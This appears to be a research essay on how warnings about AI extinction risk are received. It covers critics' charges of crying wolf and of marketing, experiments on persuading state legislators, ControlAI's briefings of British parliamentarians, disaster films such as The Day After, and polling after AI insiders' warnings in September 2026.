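Several critics accuse AI insiders of crying wolf. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, lists failed predictions, including Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's claim 15 years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years.

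Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither measures whether failed predictions make people trust the next warning less. Jones's examples come from company founders rather than safety researchers, and most are promises, not warnings. Many warnings about AI can't have failed yet, because they give no date or the date hasn't arrived.

A warning that gives a probability is even harder to prove wrong. Jones reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next ten years or so at 10%. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that this figure is right and that there is no danger at all. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the chance that Hubinger was right becomes

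(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

The listener should trust Hubinger almost as much as before. If the forecast had been 90%, the same calculation would give about 9%, and the listener should trust the forecaster far less.

Real audiences may not make this distinction and may remember only that someone said AI would kill everyone. Stories make the problem worse, because a film about a 10% chance of a massacre has to show the massacre. *AI 2027* also has a year in its title, which critics may quote if that year passes uneventfully, whatever probabilities the team gave. A later date would delay this criticism but make the danger seem less urgent.

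People who warn of extinction also can't build credibility the way flood forecasters do, by being proved right. Nobody would survive to see a prediction of extinction come true, so the public only ever sees such predictions fail. Only smaller incidents can publicly vindicate the people who give these warnings.

### Is the warning an advertisement?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a widely shared post that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon added. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *Fortune* that a warning can be sincere and still work as marketing (*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for enormous stock market listings. Investors want to own the most powerful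 technology in history, and a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Customers may reason that such a technology can certainly handle everyday tasks such as answering email.

Other critics had made the same case a few weeks earlier. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) observes that talk of extinction hasn't hurt the companies' business. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of "rogue" AI generate press coverage and impress investors.

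None of this shows the warnings are false. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real and that the sales pitch may be unintentional. It is also unclear how well the pitch works. The companies' success has many other causes, and the themes of the more than 70 AI commercials Serazio studied included empowerment and efficiency. If warnings of catastrophe helped sell software, one might expect the commercials to use them. This is a weaker reply to Marx, because companies can give customers and investors different messages.

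The objection also fits some speakers much better than others. An executive who warns about AI while building it may profit from the warning. Soares works for a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop, and Coxon gave up a job. In theory, a warning should be more convincing when the speaker gives something up, because someone who only wanted money would have kept quiet or stayed. But Serazio counts Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch too, and the public may not make exceptions either.

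Van Eck and van der Meer cite evidence that climate scientists can lose credibility if people think they have a large carbon footprint. This may also apply to AI executives, because audiences seem to notice when people act against their own warnings, and running an AI company is a more obvious contradiction than taking a flight. The damage may not last, though. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* describes the "sleeper effect", studied by Hovland and Weiss in 1951, in which messages from untrustworthy sources become more credible over time because people forget where they came from. Someone who dismisses an AI executive's warning today might therefore partly believe it next year.

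An experiment could test the sales-pitch objection by giving every group the same warning but attributing it to a different speaker in each, such as a chief executive, an employee who resigned over the risk, or a professor with no stake in the industry. About 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two speakers. Roniger and Ward's team varied the content of the message but not the speaker, so their results can't show whether the speaker matters.

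### Is the cost higher for AI?

The claims about AI warnings differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Frightening texts seem less credible | Roniger's randomised experiment |
| Early dates seem less credible | Menon and Zhang's guess about why the 2060 forecast worked best |
| Executives make weak messengers | Engagious's focus groups, in which conservatives were unconvinced and liberals fairly convinced |
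| A real incident makes catastrophe more plausible | Engagious's focus groups, without random assignment |
| The link with science fiction makes warnings sound silly | Argument; Engagious's participants brought up films without dismissing the message |
| Disagreement among experts weakens warnings | Argument, with climate research as a parallel |
| The lack of a precedent weakens warnings | Argument |
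| Insiders who give something up gain trust | Argument |

Disagreement among experts is probably the most serious handicap. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) told some of its 10,527 participants how widely scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, which reduced misperceptions by 0.47 standard deviations. Nobody can honestly send the same message about AI and extinction, because experts have no such agreement. A campaigner who quotes an alarmed expert can expect an opponent to quote a calm one. But people don't need a consensus to take a danger seriously, and few would board a plane if half the engineers who had inspected it thought it might crash.

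The lack of a precedent should matter less as AI improves. Serazio recalls that an open letter in March 2023 warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a halt to developing more powerful systems. Many readers at the time knew AI only as a chatbot that made things up. People who have since watched AI do much of their job may find the letter easier to believe.

Progress could also have the opposite effect. Jones thinks that constant alarms have left people unsure what to believe, and each new model released without a disaster may make the next warning sound more routine. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether a person works with AI every day and sees what it can now do, or only follows the news, where they may mostly see the same warning again.

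## Experiments on legislators

Stuart Russell wanted *Slaughterbots* to reach people in power as well as the public, and a campaigner who can persuade legislators directly may not need a mass movement. Experiments in American state legislatures suggest that a story gets legislators' attention about as well as expert information does, but changing their positions is harder. In one experiment, a story that had worked on the public seemed to make legislators less willing to promote the policy. None of these experiments used a story about an AI catastrophe.

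### Why legislators may react differently

A member of the public who reads about parents struggling to afford childcare can support a subsidy without deciding what to cut to pay for it. Legislators have to make that decision, bargain with colleagues and defend the result to voters. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) add in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that legislators use stories to promote their own policies, so they may be more sceptical of other people's stories.

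Legislators also receive a lot of messages. In testimony to Congress, Noveck (2025) reported that Americans send it more than 81 million emails, calls and other communications a year, which is more than 400 a day for each of its 535 members. Congressional committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980. A vivid story might help an email stand out, but a busy assistant may still not pass it on to the legislator.

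### An email to every state legislator

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which two researchers, working with an AI think tank, emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of them, in late 2021. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, while the control emails instead described the think tank and linked to its website. Within each type, some emails emphasised ethics and others economic and international competition.

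The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, their 2023 paper on the experiment, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails and expert information raised it by 28%. The two effects did not differ significantly. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% rise would mean 13 or 14.

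Part of the increase may come from the links, since a legislator curious about AI has more reason to open a story or fact sheet about it than the think tank's home page linked in the control email. Comparing the story with the expert information is fairer, and the story had little or no advantage there. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about competition, so the experiment gives no sign that a story about a wrongly arrested man holds legislators' attention better than one about rivalry with China.

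Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "persuasive", but they measured attention. An opponent of AI regulation could click on the Williams story out of curiosity, or to prepare a reply. The experiment didn't track how anyone voted.

The experiment also took place almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, perhaps because the subject was new to them, and it is new to far fewer legislators now. Williams's arrest was also a real event involving local police, whom a state legislature can regulate, whereas a story about human extinction describes something that has never happened and that one state could do little to prevent.

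### A childcare story that didn't help

Winett and colleagues measured opinions instead of clicks. In autumn 2019 they invited all 7,387 state and territorial legislators with a working email address to take a survey, and analysed the answers of 623. They randomly assigned each legislator to read a story, a plain argument for the same policies, a shortened story with the argument, or nothing.

The story follows Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who can't find good, affordable care for their two children when Alisha wants to return to work. Its message is that every family should have the childcare it needs, whatever its starting point, and that the state should provide subsidies. Legislators then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, their support for the policies and how likely they were to discuss them with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask for a staff briefing. The intervals below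 are calculated from the published p-values, and asterisks mark significant differences from the plain argument.

| Outcome | Story compared with no message | 95% interval | Story compared with plain argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy support | −0.27 | −0.69 to 0.15 | −0.31 |
| Intention to promote the policies | −0.36 | −0.71 to −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Agreement with arguments for | −0.30 | −0.62 to 0.02 | −0.37* |
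| Agreement with arguments against | +0.42 | 0.06 to 0.78 | +0.49* |

Every estimate is in the opposite direction from what a campaigner would want. Intentions fell by about 0.23 standard deviations, roughly as much as a successful message might raise them. The evidence that the story did harm is not strong, though. Winett and colleagues preregistered two main outcomes, policy support and intentions, and the result for intentions would no longer be significant after an ordinary correction for testing both. There is better evidence that the story failed to help, because the interval for policy support makes a gain of more than 0.15 points implausible.

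The researchers also left out 58 people who spent less than 20 seconds on a message. The control group had no message to read, so all 58 must have come from the other groups. As in the letters trial, such exclusions could have biased the results in either direction.

The story reduced agreement with the arguments for childcare by 0.57 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, and it also had a larger effect among fiscal conservatives than among fiscal liberals. But Winett and colleagues ran twelve tests of whether party or ideology changed the story's effects, and only the party difference in agreement with these arguments was significant (p = 0.047), so the pattern is plausible but not well established.

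Surprisingly, the same story had increased support among the general public that same autumn, regardless of party. It had worked better than the plain argument among the people least likely to support the policies. Winett and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference lies in the audience rather than the story. Liberal legislators already supported the policies at above 6 out of 7, which left little room for a rise. Conservatives started near 3 and may have held more firmly to their position, because they work in a highly partisan setting and most had already dealt with childcare bills and had a record to defend. However, sitting on a health or education committee made no difference to the results, which counts slightly against the idea that experience with the issue explains them.

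### The same facts from a staffer and a lobbyist

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether factual information, rather than stories, influences legislators. In a Southern state legislature, a staffer for a group of legislators interested in veterans briefed members privately on randomly chosen bills. The briefings raised the share who cosponsored a bill by about 5 percentage points, an increase of 60% over the usual rate. One briefing pointed out a drafting flaw, and legislators who received it became less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it. This is one of the few experiments in which a message to legislators changed their votes. However, the briefings mainly persuaded legislators who were already likely to support a bill, and left likely opponents unconvinced.

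*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes an experiment from the following year, in which the staffer and a citizen advocate gave the same kind of briefing to different legislators. The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew many of the members and had once interned in the legislature. He met 22 of his 24 legislators, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points, after an adjustment for which bills came up.

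Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and find a nonpartisan staffer more credible. They may be right, but this part of the study compared one staffer with one advocate, and the two may have differed in skill as well as in job. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he held the earlier meetings himself, and a researcher who designs a study may be unusually good at giving its briefings.

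In three more experiments in a Northern state, professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research or economic forecasts about funding and asked them to tweet their support. These had no detectable effect either. In two of the experiments, the lobbyist also asked the control group to tweet, so these experiments tested only the effect of adding research to the request. In the last one, nobody in either group tweeted, which suggests that tweeting was too rare to be a useful measure.

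Other trials suggest that relationships with legislators and their staff matter as well as facts. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a randomised trial in which pairing researchers with congressional offices increased the use of research in legislation. A film can't build these relationships, so it may do more for a campaign by helping it get a first meeting.

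### Can the results be reconciled?

The results for the AI emails and the childcare story seem less contradictory given that the researchers measured different outcomes. Clicking on a link commits a legislator to nothing, whereas promoting a subsidy means spending public money and perhaps annoying one's party. The same story could easily get a legislator to open an email without persuading them.

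The issues also differed. Childcare was an old and partisan subject in 2019, while many legislators had hardly thought about AI in 2021. People who haven't yet taken a position have less to defend, so legislators may resist a story about AI less than one about childcare. There is little research on what legislators did think about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on the subject, a survey of 690 local officials.

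That advantage could disappear if AI becomes a party issue. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, found that even emailed evidence about childhood trauma affected legislators' engagement differently depending on their party. No experiment has changed the issue, the source and the outcome one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The available results suggest that campaigners should use a story to get a legislator's attention, then rely on a trusted source and a specific proposal.

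### From the public to Congress

Winett and colleagues suggest that if a story works on voters but not on legislators, campaigners could tell it to voters and let them put pressure on their representatives. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan that gives this some support. Phone calls from an interest group's staff didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but calls from constituents seemed to.

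The main evidence on AI comes from Twitter. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI with the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent between 2017 and 2019. The table shows how many more tweets members sent in weeks when public tweeting on the same subject was one standard deviation higher.

| Subject | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets by Congress | Increase | p-value |
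|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics and social effects | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

Members of Congress talked more about AI when the public did. The reverse relationship was much weaker, at about 2%. A second model that looked at earlier weeks also found that the public led, which makes it less likely that Congress was setting the topic. But a news story could have prompted both groups to tweet, and Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation.

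Schiff concludes that public discussion of AI's economic promise influenced Congress but public discussion of its ethics did not, which would be discouraging for people who want to spread a warning. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the 13% increase for ethics is not far below the 20% increase for economic promise, and the ethics result may have missed statistical significance only because tweets about ethics were rarer.

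People who use the hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the public, and many probably work in technology. Only 5% of their tweets mentioned ethics or social effects, compared with 28% of Congress's tweets about AI, so members of Congress must have picked up much of their interest in ethics elsewhere. Schiff's earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), found that experts mainly drove the American AI agenda and that the public had little part in shaping specific policies. Tweets are weak evidence about legislation, and both studies predate the public's everyday use of AI.

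### Briefings about extinction

Since 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, has taken the extinction warning directly to politicians. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians and their staff up to February 2026. The campaign asks them to sign a statement that experts and AI executives want the risk of extinction to be a global priority, and that the most powerful systems need binding rules. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties have signed, although staffers and members of Parliament (MPs) who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

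So the word doesn't put every politician off. The effect of the briefings is harder to judge. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the campaign had 125 signatories by May 2026, and that about 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported it signed after a meeting. The analysts are members of a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare this conflict of interest. They compare the campaign with eight others and find that it gathered signatories unusually fast for its size.

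The 48.5% conversion rate does not measure how much the meetings changed politicians' willingness to sign. Politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more worried than those who ignore the email, and some might have signed anyway. The request was also fairly modest, because signing meant asking the government to deliver rules it had already promised. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress were making politicians more receptive over the same period.

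García Martínez also writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster" as supporters recruit their colleagues, but the signature counts don't clearly support this. The campaign passed 100 supporters around December 2025, after 12 to 15 months, depending on which of its published starting dates one uses. It therefore gained about seven or eight a month in that period, then at most 25 in the next five months, or about five a month. Support may have deepened instead, since some signatories have gone on to speak in debates and call for a ban, which takes more commitment than signing.

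*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and says the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be. An MP has since introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Nobody knows which of these political acts would have happened without the briefings.

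Having voters email politicians looks less efficient so far. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to take a meeting.

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation. Witte's point about efficacy may apply even to people with far more power than the average voter. A single parliamentarian can't stop an AI company in California, but can ask a minister a question or propose an amendment.

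ControlAI could measure its effect by choosing at random which politicians to approach first. If 5% of MPs would sign without an invitation to a briefing and 15% would sign with one, a trial with about 140 MPs in each group, out of 650 in the House of Commons, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A campaign could also tell half of the politicians it meets a story about an AI disaster and give the other half the same facts without the story. Long trials with legislators are feasible. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, researchers sent randomly chosen state offices up to 75 emails over about a year and studied how legislators used research in public. The main difficulty in Parliament would be that briefed MPs might persuade colleagues in the control group, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

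## Films and public warnings outside the laboratory

Most of the earlier experiments gave people a message lasting a few minutes and measured its effect soon afterwards. Films and public warnings can reach millions of people, but their effects are harder to measure because people choose what they watch and other events can change their minds at the same time. Researchers who studied famous disaster films dealt with these problems in different ways, and found that the films raised concern and sometimes changed behaviour, though usually not for long. In September 2026 several AI researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Politicians responded within weeks and some people became more worried, but there is little evidence that the wider public did much about it.

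### A nuclear war on television

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. The film follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear attack and the sickness afterwards. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze hoped it would turn the public against President Reagan's arms build-up, and many conservatives feared it would. The audience was so large that a big change among viewers should have been visible in national polls, but pollsters found little immediate change in opinions on defence policy.

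In *Fallout from The Day After* (1989), the psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak reported that the film made viewers more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and more inclined to join antinuclear activities. They asked questions before and after the broadcast, which gives some protection against self-selection because researchers can check whether viewers already differed from other people. The comparison is less able to separate the film's effects from those of other events, because ABC showed a debate between well-known experts straight after the film and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany that same week.

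The film may have influenced President Reagan more than it influenced poll results. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. The diary entry can't show that the film contributed to the treaty, which also depended on a change of Soviet leader.

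### Two climate films

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change causes a sudden ice age that freezes New York. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed Americans around the time of the film's release and found that 83% of viewers were worried about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to say they would take action, such as contacting politicians.

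People who already worry about the climate were probably more likely to see the film, so Leiserowitz adjusted for differences such as age and politics. Viewers still saw more risk than non-viewers. The adjustment could cover only traits the survey measured, so part of the gap may still reflect who chose to see the film.

Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would hardly have changed national opinion. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it in the cinema, so the effect on the country would have been

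0.10 × 11 ≈ 1 percentage point,

which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The same arithmetic applies to *AI 2027* or Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Either could have a strong effect on its readers and leave no trace in national surveys.

For *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned British cinemagoers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Everyone had chosen to see the film, so the study avoids comparing viewers with non-viewers, but its results apply only to people who would go to such a film. After the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act. They also thought extreme climate events were less likely, perhaps because the film was so far-fetched. If a film about AI had the same effect, its audience could leave more anxious about AI but less convinced that the catastrophe it showed could happen.

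The best evidence that a film can change behaviour comes from *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore's documentary about climate change. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore effect*, studied purchases of carbon offsets, which let people pay someone else to cut emissions on their behalf. He compared areas within ten miles of where the film was showing with areas farther away, before and after its release. In the two months after the release, purchases rose by 50% in the nearby areas relative to the others.

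Cinemas that show political documentaries tend to be in particular kinds of town, so the two sets of areas were not identical. But their offset purchases followed similar patterns at other times, which makes it hard to explain the rise without the film. However, Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought an offset because of the film bought another a year later.

One person can buy a carbon offset online in a few minutes, but nobody sells an equivalent for the risk of human extinction. *An Inconvenient Truth* is also mostly a lecture with graphs and photographs, so it doesn't show what an invented story could do. Nolan (2010), in *An Inconvenient Truth Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, found that viewers' greater willingness to act did not necessarily turn into action.

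### Do films about killer robots change views on weapons?

Films about dangerous machines may have shaped people's opinions before any campaigner spoke to them. Young and Carpenter (2018) tested this in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* by asking Americans which frightening films about armed AI they had seen and what they thought of fully autonomous weapons. Those who had seen more of the films were more opposed to the weapons.

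Participants were not randomly assigned to watch *The Terminator*, so opposition to the weapons could lead people to watch such films, or some other difference between science fiction fans and everyone else could explain the link. To address this, Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions, so that some participants were reminded of the films before they answered questions about weapons. This reminder strengthened the link between films and opposition among people who had seen many of the films.

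So a campaigner who mentions Skynet may get a response only from people who already know and fear it. The study also measured opinions about a weapon that governments could ban. It didn't measure what anyone did about it, or whether films affect views on AI that escapes human control.

### The warnings of September 2026

The most prominent public warnings about AI so far came within five days in September 2026. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the timeline. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately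 pace the growth of AI's capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

When asked on 11 September about the risk of extinction, President Trump said he had no concerns about it and was worried about losing to China. He soon began calling the fears a hoax.

Unlike *Slaughterbots*, these warnings did not depict a particular catastrophe in scenes, and Hubinger gave a probability. But a researcher giving up his job because he thought his employer might kill everyone is itself a story, with the advantage of being true. Some people reacted emotionally. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, a mother of three who runs an organisation on AI and jobs, read the posts after taking her children to school and stopped in the street. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said, and she cleared her schedule.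 Kinder already worked on AI policy, so her response is weak evidence of what most parents did.

The events of September 2026 are therefore more a test of insiders' public warnings than of stories. There was also no control group, because nearly everyone who follows the news heard the warnings at about the same time.

### Did people become more worried?

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22% saw very little risk or none.

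In a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults said that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. This is ten points higher than the Public First figure, but the difference may not reflect a rise in concern, because YouGov asked how likely the outcome was and Public First asked how large the risk was. A person who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably call that a moderate risk, but would be unlikely to call it "somewhat likely".

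Other polls show how much wording matters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from early summer, and YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about human extinction that spring. Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) three weeks after the warnings.

| Poll | When | What people said | Share |
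|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

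Differences in the questions, answer options and samples are a far more plausible explanation for the 26-point gap than a real change in opinion, which would mean that the share of people who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity halved between October and June for no obvious reason. If such differences can produce a gap of 26 points, we can't conclude anything from a gap of ten.

YouGov's own question about the end of the human race is a better guide, because the firm has asked it with the same wording since 2023. In the first poll, in April of that year, 46% of more than 20,000 adults were very or somewhat concerned. A second poll that month asked different questions beforehand and got almost the same result. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs. It then rose in YouGov's polls to 37% in March 2025, 43% in June and 45% by the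 beginning of April 2026.

Five months before Coxon resigned, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been three years earlier. The first poll came just after the open letter of March 2023. Concern fell over the next 20 months, which would fit the idea that the effect of a warning fades, but there is no earlier poll to show that the letter had raised concern.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, between the polls that found 37% and 43%, but few Americans can have read it in the two months before the second poll. A poll of about 1,100 people can also be off by nearly four points in either direction. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out that September, and the figure hardly changed between June 2025 and April 2026.

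In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Since the overall figure in April 2026 was close to that of 2023, much of the liberals' increase probably came after April. Some of it may still have come from other news over the summer, before the warnings.

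Two more polls, both by YouGov, had similar results. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in interviews on 18–21 September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain after the week's warnings.

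By contrast, when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. A person could believe Hubinger and still find a chatbot useful at work, so this question may be a poor measure of fear of extinction. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* criticized YouGov's question because "concerned" could mean that a person thinks the outcome is likely, or that they think it would be terrible. If the warnings persuaded people that extinction is possible without making it feel more terrible, answers about concern might understate the change.

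The warnings probably raised concern about extinction, mainly among liberals. The size of the rise is uncertain, and the difference between 63% and 53% does not measure it.

### Support for a pause depends on the alternatives

In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. A pause was favoured by 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and by 44% of Trump voters, slightly more than the 40% of Trump voters who wanted development to continue.

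Many people seem to choose a milder option when a poll offers one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Politico's 48% may therefore include people who wanted more caution and had no other way to say so.

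It is also unclear whether the warnings raised support for rules, because support was already high. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. After the warnings, Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first. These majorities can't show a change without answers to the same questions from before September.

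One comparison even shows less concern after the warnings than before. In a YouGov (2026) poll in May, 71% said that AI was developing too fast. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% said so in a new AP-NORC poll. The polls came from different pollsters, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the warnings backfired. But the comparison suggests that most of the public's unease about the speed of AI predated the resignations.

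The split between the parties could matter more for legislation than the averages. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023. If concern about extinction becomes a liberal opinion, Republican legislators may come to see stories about it as coming from the other party, as they seemed to see the childcare story. The split is not yet deep, since 60% of Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk.

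### "Nothing happened"

SmarterArticles argues that the public's behaviour did not change. Insiders had spoken out about AI, chief executives had agreed with them, and the press had covered the warnings widely, but in the blog's words, "Nothing happened." Millions of people read that AI might kill them and kept using chatbots for tasks such as drafting emails.

The gap between belief and priority was certainly wide before September. In the survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 points out of the 27, so the share of believers who ranked AI highly was

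2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%,

almost the same as among voters in general. Rounding makes this figure rough, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to how people ranked the issue.

The blog's other evidence is weaker. It points out that healthcare topped Gallup's list of national worries in March 2026 and that AI wasn't on it. But Gallup asked about only 16 categories, and people couldn't rate a worry that wasn't among them. The blog's "most exact measure of the gap" is a march of about 300 people through the King's Cross area of London, the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, according to the campaign group PauseAI. That is tiny beside the majorities in the polls. But the march took place on 28 February, more than six months before the warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them, only how small the movement was beforehand.

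The blog post also appeared only five weeks after Coxon's resignation, which left little time for anyone to organise a march or for a new voter group to show up in an election. Donations to AI safety groups and messages to Congress could have risen faster. A jump in either in the second week of September would be strong evidence of action that takes money or effort, but no counts of them seem to be public.

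People may also have done nothing because they had nothing obvious to do. The warnings said that the danger was enormous and that even the companies had no reliable plan, and the people asking for a slowdown were the ones running the companies. Witte's model would predict little action from ordinary readers in that position. Distrust of the messengers may have discouraged action too. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings and 26% took the warnings for marketing, but in Quinnipiac's poll 74% had little or no trust in those leaders.

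### Politics within weeks

Politicians and companies moved faster than the public. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that by 16 September Senator Chris Van Hollen was calling on the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Altman had promised that OpenAI would match the first of Anthropic's commitments. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems, and set penalties similar to those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

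That bill is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but the warnings didn't produce it. Sanders and Casar had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The warnings may have brought it more attention and sponsors. But if you looked only at the unveiling, it would seem that a warning had led to the bill.

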